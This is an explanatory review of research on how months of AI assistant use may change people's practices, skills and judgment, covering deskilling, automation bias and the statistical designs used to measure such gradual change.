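# Measuring how months of AI assistant use change the way people work

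## What months of assistant use could change in a person

An AI assistant is a system that helps a person with tasks at work, such as a chatbot that drafts letters, a coding agent that writes and runs software, or a diagnostic aid that marks suspicious spots on a medical image. Someone who uses one every day for months may start to work differently, do some things less well alone, or check the output less closely. Psychologists, physicians, economists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have only recently begun to measure such changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists the lack of long-term evidence among the main difficulties for policymakers. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to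 2025 and found none on deskilling, the loss of a skill. Many of the field's concepts therefore come from older research on autopilots and control rooms.

### Practices, skills and judgment

Long use could change three things in a person, and a study that measures one of them can miss the other two.

Practices are how a person works, including which tasks they take on, which parts they hand over, and how and when they check the result. In the longitudinal study *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), acceptance of AI as normal for "regular works" rose from 19.0% to 65.2% across three waves. The paper treats this rise as part of a deskilling pattern. But the figure alone shows only a change in practice, and people can change how they work without losing the ability to work the old way.

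Skills are what a person can do, measured here by unaided performance, or how well the person does a task without the assistant. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, separate learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. People who train on cognitive tests get better at those tests and at little else, which suggests that basic abilities are hard to improve or weaken. Cash and colleagues infer that handing a task to an assistant puts the skill for that task at more risk than it does basic abilities. They leave open what decades of use, or use from early childhood, might do.

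Judgment is a person's sense of when to accept, question or reject the assistant's output. It can fail through too much trust or too little. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI tools for clinical notes, cites a study in which clinicians who received wrong automated advice on prescriptions abandoned their own correct answer in about 5% of cases. In another study it cites, physicians with access to ChatGPT did no better than physicians without it, although ChatGPT alone did better than the physicians.

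Skill and judgment also need different tests. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues point out in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) that excessive trust in a tool ends when the tool is removed, because there is no longer any output to accept. A lost skill, however, is still missing after the tool is removed. A withdrawal test, which measures people's performance without the assistant after a period of use, can therefore reveal a loss of skill but not poor judgment. To detect poor judgment, a researcher has to leave the assistant in place and observe what people do when it is wrong.

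### Better together, worse alone

Assisted performance is how well the person and the assistant do a task together. It depends on the assistant's ability as well as the person's, so it can rise while unaided performance falls.

Suppose a lawyer reviews a set of contracts that contains 100 faulty clauses. In January she finds 80 alone. Her new AI assistant finds 85 alone, and she catches 8 of the 15 it misses, so together they find 93. By December the vendor has improved the assistant, which now finds 94 in a similar set. The lawyer has had less practice and reads less closely, so she catches only 2 of the 6 it misses.

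| Faulty clauses found, out of 100 (invented figures) | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer alone (unaided performance) | 80 | 70 |
| Assistant alone | 85 | 94 |
| Lawyer and assistant (assisted performance) | 93 | 96 |

Her firm sees only the bottom row, which has improved, but without the assistant she would now miss 30 clauses, up from 20 a year earlier. The firm could have recorded a gain even without the vendor's upgrade. If the assistant had still found 85 clauses and the lawyer had caught only 3 of the 15 it missed, together they would have found 88. That is fewer than in January but more than she ever found alone, so the firm would have recorded a gain if it compared December with the time before the assistant.

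Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, put the same distinction into formulas. Q_H is the person's performance alone, Q_A is the assistant's alone, and Q_HA is the pair's. The gain from working together is (Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)) / max(Q_H, Q_A), the pair's margin over whichever of the two does better alone. For the lawyer, it shrinks from 8/85, about 9%, to 2/94, about 2%. The drift rate is the change in Q_H between two tests without the assistant, divided by the time between them. The lawyer's score fell by 10 clauses over eleven months, a drift rate of about −0.9 clauses a month. Di Santi and Florida regard an arrangement as sustainable only if the drift rate is zero or positive. They have tried their measures only in a computer simulation where they set the rate of skill loss themselves, so the formulas offer a way to track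 changes in skill but no evidence that skills decay.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people performed better while they had access to generative AI, but had no advantage, and sometimes a disadvantage, once access ended.

### Mechanisms

The simplest explanation is that skills fade without practice. According to Macnamara and colleagues, they fade more in tasks that demand thought than in mainly physical ones. They describe a test of pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with heavy automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. Their thinking had suffered far more. They lost track of the aircraft's position and the next steps, and they failed to recognize and handle instrument failures. Since AI assistants take over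 pattern recognition and reasoning, Macnamara and colleagues expect them to cause greater losses than autopilots did. This was a prediction by analogy in 2024, and they knew of no research that had tested it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) stresses that the best-known field study since then, on colonoscopy, is contested.

People may not notice that they are losing a skill. A surgeon who uses an AI assistant still operates successfully, so she has no obvious reason to suspect that she has lost some of her skill, whereas a pianist who gives up the piano knows that she has stopped practising. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, nonetheless calls deskilling the most visible way for skill to fail, because assessments that once showed competence will show the decline. This can be true only where someone assesses people without the assistant.

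Checking also declines as people come to trust an assistant. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) identifies automation bias as a particular danger with systems that work reliably most of the time. Some decline in checking is sensible as an assistant improves, because there are fewer errors to find, but it becomes a problem when checking falls faster than the error rate. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and its user catches 80, so 20 get through. A later version makes only 30 errors in 1,000 answers, but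 the user now trusts it and catches only 6, so 24 get through, more than with the earlier version.

An assistant can also teach. Cash and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people who treat AI output as an example to emulate, or who use AI as a collaborator that gives feedback, later do better without it. The effect seems to depend largely on how much of the reasoning people do themselves. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked a simulated assistant for help did worse after it was gone. Weaker solvers may simply have asked more often, but in the paper's statistical model, later ability was tied less to the number of requests than to how much independent reasoning people kept up while help was available. Assistants that withhold answers and ask guiding questions can prevent skill losses, according to *Designing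 Against Deskilling* (2026), but have not yet left people better off than those who had no AI. An AI system's errors or bias can also reinforce incorrect behavior, which Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) call "mis-skilling" in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*.

Finally, repetition forms habits. Each request may be reasonable, even efficient, but *AI as Teammate* attributes the harm to their accumulation. Convenience also encourages repeated use. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people used the assistant more when requests were more convenient, though the experiment was too short to show a habit forming. Habits determine which parts of the job a person still practises. They can also protect a skill, as when someone always drafts an answer before opening the assistant.

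### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how several of these mechanisms combine. She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers who thought human operators were unreliable automated whatever they could. Operators were left with the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate, which were mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

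Taking over requires skill that operators maintain through practice, and automation has removed that practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may be a beginner again. Operators also usually have to take over when the system has failed under unusual conditions, which call for more skill than normal work does. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

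Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens. Operators who are required to log readings can write them down without taking them in. If the computer decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She recommended a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator.

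Not all of this carries over to office work. Bainbridge's operators often had only minutes or seconds, whereas a lawyer with a draft contract can usually take her time, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. But the point about practice doesn't depend on time pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to AI agents, arguing that continued use weakens the abilities people need to oversee them.

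### Deskilling and never-skilling

The people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had skills from once running them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The current term for this problem is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because the assistant did the work from the start. Natali and colleagues (2025) call the loss of chances to learn "upskilling inhibition" in *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*.

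Losing a skill and never learning it have to be measured differently. A deskilled person's decline shows up against their own past score. A trainee's score may rise throughout even though the assistant is slowing her learning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she goes from 40 to 55 points in a year with an assistant and would have reached 75 without one. Her drift rate is positive, and only a comparison with similar trainees who had no assistant would reveal the missing 20 points. The remedies also differ, because a deskilled professional can return to a practice that once worked, while someone who never learned the skill needs to be trained for the first time.

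Age and rank do not determine whether a person risks never-skilling or deskilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a clinician with long general experience may meet a condition of which they have little or no mental picture. If they rely on an assistant for that condition, they risk never learning that part of the job (never-skilling) while losing skills they already have in the rest (deskilling). A senior programmer who uses an assistant to work in an unfamiliar language runs the same two risks.

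### When a lost skill matters

One objection is that these changes don't matter if the assistant is always available. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) quotes the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who notes that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, yet few would give it up for that reason. In the newsletter samirgrovermd, a physician calls it inefficient to insist on doing a task manually where a safe, regulated, automated solution exists. Macnamara and colleagues, who worry about skill loss, grant that it may be of little concern where relying on AI gives close to optimal performance.

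The first argument for maintaining skill is that people need it to catch the assistant's errors. This holds as long as the person notices things the assistant misses, like the 8 clauses the lawyer caught in January. The argument weakens as assistants improve. A person who catches almost nothing the assistant misses, or who changes answers that were right, adds little by staying skilled, and Bainbridge's doubts about people checking a computer that outperforms them apply.

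Even a flawless assistant can be unavailable. Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who had relied on an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. Once it was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. How much this matters depends on whether the work can wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and an accounts department can often stop for a day.

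The need to train successors takes the longest to become apparent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that if a skill takes years to master and people master it in junior jobs, automating those jobs may prevent new experts from developing. Individual employers may not notice, since each can hire experts whom others trained earlier.

The objection holds, then, for a skill that meets four conditions: losing it leaves no important errors uncaught, the work can stop safely during an outage, enough other people keep the skill to teach it and repair the system, and no other needed skill depends on it. Mental arithmetic at a shop counter probably qualifies. Flying by hand does not, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air. After a rise in near misses, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots regularly use their manual skills.

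## How a study can detect gradual change

A firm may want to know whether six months with an AI assistant have made its lawyers worse at finding faulty clauses. The effect on each lawyer is her unaided test score after those six months minus the score she would have had on the same test, on the same day, if she had spent the six months without the assistant. Researchers can observe only one of these scores, so they have to estimate the missing one from other people or other dates. The estimate is wrong to the extent that those people or dates differ in something besides the assistant.

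The difference between how people perform with and without the tool on the same day is much easier to measure than gradual change. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this difference the "tool-removal cost" and separates it from the effect of past use on later unaided performance. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people who practised fact-checking with AI later judge 70% of new claims correctly on their own, as do people who practised without AI, while people who had no practice reach 60%. The AI group scores 20 points higher when they have the tool. Those 20 points measure how useful the tool is now and don't measure lost skill. Past AI use makes no difference compared with practice by hand, and it helps by 10 points compared with no practice. For a working professional, the relevant comparison is usually with colleagues who kept doing the job by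 hand.

### Tenure, calendar date and start date

When people who have used an assistant for different lengths of time score differently, the difference can have several causes. Tenure, the time since a person began using the assistant, equals the calendar date minus the start date. Experience may change people's scores, but so may changes in the work over time, such as harder cases or a rising workload. Early adopters may also have been better or worse at the job to begin with. The invented scores below show why these explanations are hard to separate.

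| Average unaided score | Tested in July 2026 | Tested in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Started in January 2026 | 74 | 68 |
| Started in July 2026 | 80 | 74 |

One explanation is that everyone starts at 80 and loses a point for each month of use. Another is that use has no effect, the test cases become a point harder each month, and the July starters were 6 points better from the outset. Both fit all four scores exactly. More tests or more starting groups would not settle the matter if the scores kept following the same straight lines. In general, let

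score = a + b × tenure + c × date + d × start date

Tenure always equals the date minus the start date. If b, c and d are the coefficients on tenure, date and start date, then adding any number to b, subtracting it from c and adding it to d leaves every predicted score unchanged.

Sociologists face this problem when they try to separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year, because age equals survey year minus birth year. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, stress that only the straight-line parts of the three effects are inseparable. Researchers can still estimate bends and jumps. If scores dropped sharply in every group's third month of use, whatever the date, tenure would be the natural explanation. A slow, steady loss of skill is harder to attribute because it is close to a straight line.

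A single survey comparing people with different tenures estimates b − d, which mixes the effect of experience with the traits of early starters. Following one starting group over time estimates b + c, which mixes the effect of experience with changes over calendar time. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. As the sessions went on, participants felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent, whether or not it was personalized. The paper attributes these trends to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every participant used a chatbot, so the trends could also reflect growing familiarity with the questionnaire or anything else that changed during the week.

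Model updates are a fourth influence. If the vendor updates the assistant for everyone on the same day, the update becomes part of the calendar effect on assisted performance, and researchers can remove it by comparing people who use the same version on the same day. The effect on skill is harder to remove, because people who started in January may have practiced for months by correcting errors that the July version no longer makes. Six months of tenure would then affect skill differently in each starting group, and no single value of b would describe them all.

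Researchers can solve this problem in two ways. The first is to add people who never use the assistant and measure the calendar effect from their scores. In the table's example, if non-users' scores stayed level between July and January, that would support the first explanation, while a 6-point fall would support the second. The second way is to assign start dates at random, which makes early and late starters alike on average, so that d is zero.

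### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences estimate uses a comparison group to subtract the calendar effect:

effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

If users fall from 80 to 74 while the comparison group falls from 82 to 80, the estimate is −6 − (−2) = −4 points. The groups need not start at the same level. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, and that nobody changes in anticipation of it (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021, *Revisiting Event Study Designs*). Both assumptions may fail with AI assistants. A firm may give the assistant first to its most overworked department, where checking would have slipped anyway. Employees who know that an assistant is coming may stop practising before it arrives.

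When people start at different times, the conventional analysis can miss exactly the kind of effect that grows with use. It runs one regression on all the data, with a term for each person, a term for each month and a single term for having the tool. Borusyak and colleagues work through a case with three months and two groups, in which group A starts in month 2 and group B in month 3. The regression's estimate equals

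A's effect in month 2 + ½ × B's effect in month 3 − ½ × A's effect in month 3

The last term has a minus sign because the regression also uses group A as a comparison for group B, although A is still changing. If an assistant lowers people's scores by 2 points in their first month of use and 6 points in their second, the estimate is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, even though both groups have lost skill. Borusyak and colleagues instead use only observations without the tool to estimate the normal level for each person and month, project those levels forward, and subtract the projection from each user's actual score.

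The method still needs a comparison group of people who don't yet have the tool. If everyone eventually gets it, researchers can measure its effects only over a period as long as the gap between the first and last start dates. If the first team starts in January and the last in July, researchers can estimate effects for the January team's first six months. From July on, there is no team without the assistant to compare against, so any estimate for the ninth month of use depends on extrapolation.

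### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

If an employer offers the assistant to people at random, the two groups differ at first only by chance. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered the assistant, whether or not people use it:

intention-to-treat effect = average score of those offered − average score of those not offered

Everyone stays in the group that the random draw assigned, including people who ignore the offer. A comparison of actual users with non-users would bring back the problem of early adopters' traits. The drawback is that the non-users among those offered dilute the result. To estimate the effect on people who use the assistant because of the offer, researchers divide by the difference the offer made to use:

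effect on those who use it because of the offer = intention-to-treat effect / (share using it among those offered − share using it among those not offered)

If 60% of people offered the assistant use it, 20% of those not offered it use it anyway, and the two groups score 77.6 and 80 respectively on an unaided test, the intention-to-treat effect is −2.4 points. Dividing that by the difference in use between the groups, 0.4, gives −6 points, which economists call the local average treatment effect. This estimate applies to the 40% whose use depended on the offer, and it may not apply to people who would have used the assistant anyway or to people who would never use it.

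Dividing the offer's effect by the increase in use it caused is valid only if the offer affects scores through use alone and nobody avoids the assistant because of the offer. The result also depends on how "use" is defined. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in Microsoft's six-month Copilot trial, the offer saved 1.3 hours of email a week overall and 3.6 hours for workers whom it led to use the tool in at least half of the weeks. The larger figure attributes the whole saving to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time.

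### What to randomize

A random draw can determine who gets the assistant, but researchers can also randomize other things, and the comparison then estimates something else.

| Design | What the random draw determines | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Person-level randomization | Who gets the assistant | The effect of months of access |
| Staggered rollout | When each person or team gets it | The effect of access while others wait, then the effect of an earlier start |
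| Randomized encouragement | Who gets training, reminders or a free license | The effect of use on those whom the encouragement persuaded |
| Randomized withdrawal | Which current users must work without it | How much skill returns with practice |
| Task-level randomization | On which tasks a person may use it | The assistant's immediate help |

Randomizing individuals is the simplest design, but it is hard to maintain for months. People without the assistant find another one or copy what their colleagues do with theirs, so the groups become more alike. Randomizing whole teams reduces this mixing but leaves fewer independent units. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) cites an eight-week study of AI-supported learning that assigned its conditions to only six classes. With so few classes, one unusual class could account for much of the difference between conditions.

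Employers may find a staggered rollout easier to accept, because everyone eventually gets the assistant. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes one for teams that check work with an automated tool. Researchers would measure each team's skill before the rollout, record how much people rely on the tool and how much they practise without it, and periodically test them without it. A separately randomized training program would show whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline in skill. The analysis must still adjust for calendar time, because other things also change over the months as more teams get the tool.

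A study in which teams start using the assistant at randomly assigned dates doesn't need a group that never gets it. The statistical method in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) relies on the random start dates, and people waiting their turn may resemble users more closely than people who will never get the tool. Once the last team has started, however, researchers can only compare earlier starters with later ones.

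*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes how to compare early and late starters to measure gradual change in the effects of software features at Microsoft. It divides a feature's influence into an immediate effect and a learned effect, which depends on the time since a user first encountered the feature. When early and late starters use the same version on the same day, the date and the immediate effect are the same for both groups, so the remaining difference is the learned effect. In one Microsoft experiment, a new button on a news page drew 28% more clicks than the old one, but the gap shrank rapidly from day to day. The team concluded that users had been confused and were learning that the button no longer opened their usual email site. With an AI assistant, the learned effect on assisted work also includes growing skill at using the tool, so an unaided test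 is needed to show whether people have lost skill at the work itself.

Randomized encouragement suits workplaces where anyone can already get an assistant. Researchers promote the assistant to a random group, then divide the difference in average scores between that group and the rest by the difference in use. Any training included in the promotion must not teach the underlying skill, or it could change scores even if assistant use stayed the same. The estimate becomes less precise over time as the others take up the assistant too and the difference in use shrinks.

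Randomized withdrawal, which takes the assistant away from a randomly chosen group, works even after everyone has adopted it, but the results are easy to misread. On the first day, both groups have the same history of use, so an unaided test would show no difference on average, however much skill they had all lost. After several weeks, a gap between the groups on that test shows how much skill practice restores. Comparing one group's unaided work with the other's assisted work shows only how much performance drops when the tool is removed.

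A withdrawal test can reveal past damage only if it compares groups with different histories. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's advertising researchers gave two random groups of users different versions of the search page, often for about three months, and then gave both groups the same version. Any difference that remained came from what users had become used to. A study of AI assistants could also end by putting both groups in the same condition. If both work without the assistant, the difference between them measures skill. If both work with the same assistant, the difference reflects how people use and check it, although the former non-users will also be less familiar with it.

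Such a study yields no results until the end, so Google drew a new random sample each day from users who normally saw the old version and showed them the new version for that day only. Comparing this sample with the long-term group showed the change in behavior as it happened. For ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level quickly at first and then more slowly, following a roughly exponential curve. An employer could copy this method by lending the assistant for a day to a few randomly chosen people from the control group.

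### Why randomizing tasks misses lasting change

Some workplace trials randomize tasks instead of people, as the research organization METR did with software developers. Each person works with the assistant on some tasks and without it on others. This measures the assistant's immediate help efficiently because it removes differences between people from the comparison. It also removes lasting changes within a person, since those affect both sets of tasks.

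The difference between a person's scores with and without the assistant in the same month measures how much the assistant helps, but it doesn't show whether her unaided skill has changed. Suppose carryover, an effect of using the assistant that persists into periods or tasks without it, lowers her unaided score from 80 in January to 74 in June. If the assistant always adds 10 points, her score with it falls from 90 to 84, and the trial finds the same 10-point gain in both months.

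A trial that reports only the gap between assisted and unaided scores can make a loss of skill look like a growing benefit. If the assistant keeps a person's assisted score at 90 while her unaided score falls from 80 to 74, the gap grows from 10 points to 16. Trattner therefore recommends reporting both averages. This would show the fall, but without a control group, something else that changed over the same period might explain it.

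Carryover can also happen within a day. A programmer may learn a technique from the assistant in the morning and use it on an unassisted task in the afternoon. In a series of test tasks, some with the tool and some without, only the first task is free of such carryover.

### How many people a study needs

Gradual changes are likely to be small, and small changes require large studies. Take a fall in error-catching from 80% to 74%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the standard formula for the number of independent trials in each group is

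n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.74, this gives 7.85 × 0.3524 / 0.0036, or about 770 trials. Each trial is one error that a person could catch.

Twenty trials from one person give less information than twenty from different people, because a careful person tends to catch more in every trial. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation that lies between people. With m trials per person, the required number of trials grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 trials per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 2,230 trials, or about 111 people. Increasing the test to 100 trials per person would only reduce this to about 84 people per group, and no test length would bring it below about 77.

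Incomplete uptake raises the number of people needed much faster. In the earlier example, where the offer changed use for 40% of people, a 6-point loss among them appeared as a 2.4-point difference between the groups. Detecting that difference takes about 660 people per group. Using scores from before the rollout can reduce the number needed, because they account for some of the stable differences between people.

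The formula also treats all test cases as interchangeable. If everyone sees the same 20 contracts, the result may depend on those contracts, and adding participants won't fix that. Trattner recommends simulating the planned study with realistic variation in both people and cases.

A study that is too small can also give false reassurance. With 30 people per group and 20 trials each, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would be compatible both with no loss and with a loss larger than the one in the example. To conclude that an assistant leaves skill practically unchanged, researchers must decide in advance what range of change is negligible and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within it.

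### Attrition

Over several months, some people stop using the assistant and others leave the study. Researchers can still test those who stop using it, and an intention-to-treat analysis keeps them in their original group. Those who leave have no final score and may differ from those who stay.

If 100 users all score 80 at the start, and half of them later lose 12 points while the other half lose nothing, the true average falls to 74. If 25 of those who lost skill leave before the last test, the remaining 75 average 76, and the 6-point loss looks like a 4-point one. The estimate would still be wrong if the control group had the same dropout rate but its members left for reasons unrelated to skill.

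Equal dropout rates are weak evidence that a comparison is sound. In the five-day chatbot study by Akbulut and colleagues, 1,107 people completed the first session and 999 completed all five, with no detectable difference in dropout between the groups. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the same kinds of people left each group. Studying only long-term users creates a similar bias because, as Sadeghi and colleagues point out, they are probably the most loyal.

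Researchers can allow for dropout by recruiting more people. If 80% stay, a study that needs 111 people per group at the end should start with about 139 per group. If 10% leave each month, only 53% remain after six months, and the study should start with about 210 per group. Recruiting more people restores precision but doesn't remove the bias from dropout. To address that bias, researchers have to follow up the people who left, or at least calculate how low the missing scores would have to be to change the conclusion.

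### Repeated tests

Ru argues that claims about change over months or years require repeated measurements, including tasks done without AI. But people who repeat a test improve because they get used to it, which can hide a loss of skill. Using new cases each time reduces this problem, and a control group that takes the same tests shows how much improvement to expect from practice.

Even with a control group, unaided tests can distort the comparison because they are also practice. A monthly test resembles the short periods of manual control that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, and it might preserve the skill whose loss the researchers want to detect. AI users have more to gain from that practice than people who do the task by hand every day, so the tests would make the groups look more alike. Researchers could split each group at random and give the interim test to only one part,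 as Trattner proposes for a probe before the final test.

Tests of judgment have to include the assistant, but the vendor may have changed it since the last round. Researchers can therefore run a second test with a fixed model, or with saved outputs from one version, some of which contain known errors. If the cases are equally difficult each time, a change in how many errors people catch comes from the people rather than from an update. But people who have grown used to a newer version may trust the old one too much or recognize its mistakes too easily, so a third test with the current version can show how people and the assistant perform together now. Gan and Gan note that tests with planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

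All of these tests need correct cases as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of the ability to tell errors from correct work, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct cases has a d′ of about 2.12. If she later catches 74% and still flags 10%, her d′ falls to about 1.92, which means she has become worse at telling the two apart. If she catches 74% but flags only 7% of correct cases, her d′ stays at about 2.12, which means she has only become more reluctant to flag cases.

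A single test is too imprecise to show such a decline in one person. In an example by Gan and Gan, d′ falls by 0.20, but a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases has a standard error of about 0.25. Researchers therefore have to combine many people, tests or cases. When they predict each score from the previous one, measurement error also makes skills look less durable than they are, because part of a high score is luck that does not recur. Gan and Gan correct for this by scoring two halves of a test separately and using one half to adjust for the error in the other.

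## Short experiments that remove the assistant

The quickest test for carryover takes about an hour. Researchers give an assistant to a randomly chosen group, take it away after a few tasks, and then give everyone the same unaided test. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the resulting difference between the groups the "skilling effect", written λ_t, where t is the length of exposure.

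Short experiments with random assignment avoid the problem of separating tenure from calendar date and start date, but they cover only a very short tenure.

### Unaided work after ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports on three online trials involving 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

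| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, revised design | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% / 1% |

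The first trial probably overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but almost anyone with the assistant could solve that many. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members. In the second trial, the researchers screened people with a short pretest before anyone had help, and the exclusion rates were nearly equal. The effect shrank by more than half, to 6 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 1 to 12.

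The evidence on persistence is weaker. In the second trial, the difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The difference was clearer in the reading trial, which also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this literature, summarizes all three trials with an effect on performance of about −0.42, which matches the reading trial and is twice the estimate from the largest trial.

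### Learning something new with help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a skill that none of their participants had. They asked 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half the programmers had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

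The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). With 26 people per group, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average. Four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with the assistant completed it, so the control group learned more even though some of its members covered less of the material. The gap was widest on debugging questions, plausibly because programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Since nobody knew Trio beforehand, the quiz measured never-skilling on a small scale, not how fast experienced programmers lose skills they already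 have.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their control group away from AI. In their first two pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings. They then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help, and any who ignored the request could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

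*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this design in a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes attended four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints and withhold answers. Both the practice and the exam counted toward grades, so these students had more reason to try than people in an online study whose pay didn't depend on their answers.

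Practice scores rose by 48% with GPT Base and by 127% with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, puts the effect of GPT Base on exam scores at −0.054 (standard error 0.022) on a scale from 0 to 1, where the control group averaged 0.321. The 95% interval runs from about 3% to about 30% below the control group's average. For GPT Tutor, the effect was −0.004 (standard error 0.013), which is compatible with anything from a 9% loss to a 7% gain. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include five class sessions that did not go as assigned, for instance because the laptops arrived late.

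The students misjudged how the assistants had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

### Answers, hints and explanations

Bastani and colleagues randomized the chatbot's design, so they can attribute the difference in exam results to the design. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It withheld answers, and it rarely made mistakes because its instructions included the correct solutions. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?"

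Bastani and colleagues checked whether GPT Base's wrong answers had misled the students. If so, the exam losses should have been greater on problems where GPT Base had often failed at the matching practice problem. They found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, which made up most of the mistakes, and a weak sign for the rarer errors of arithmetic. They conclude that the main cause of the losses was students using the chatbot as a "crutch", taking answers without working through the material. The conclusion is reasonable, but a third chatbot that freely gave correct answers would have tested it more directly.

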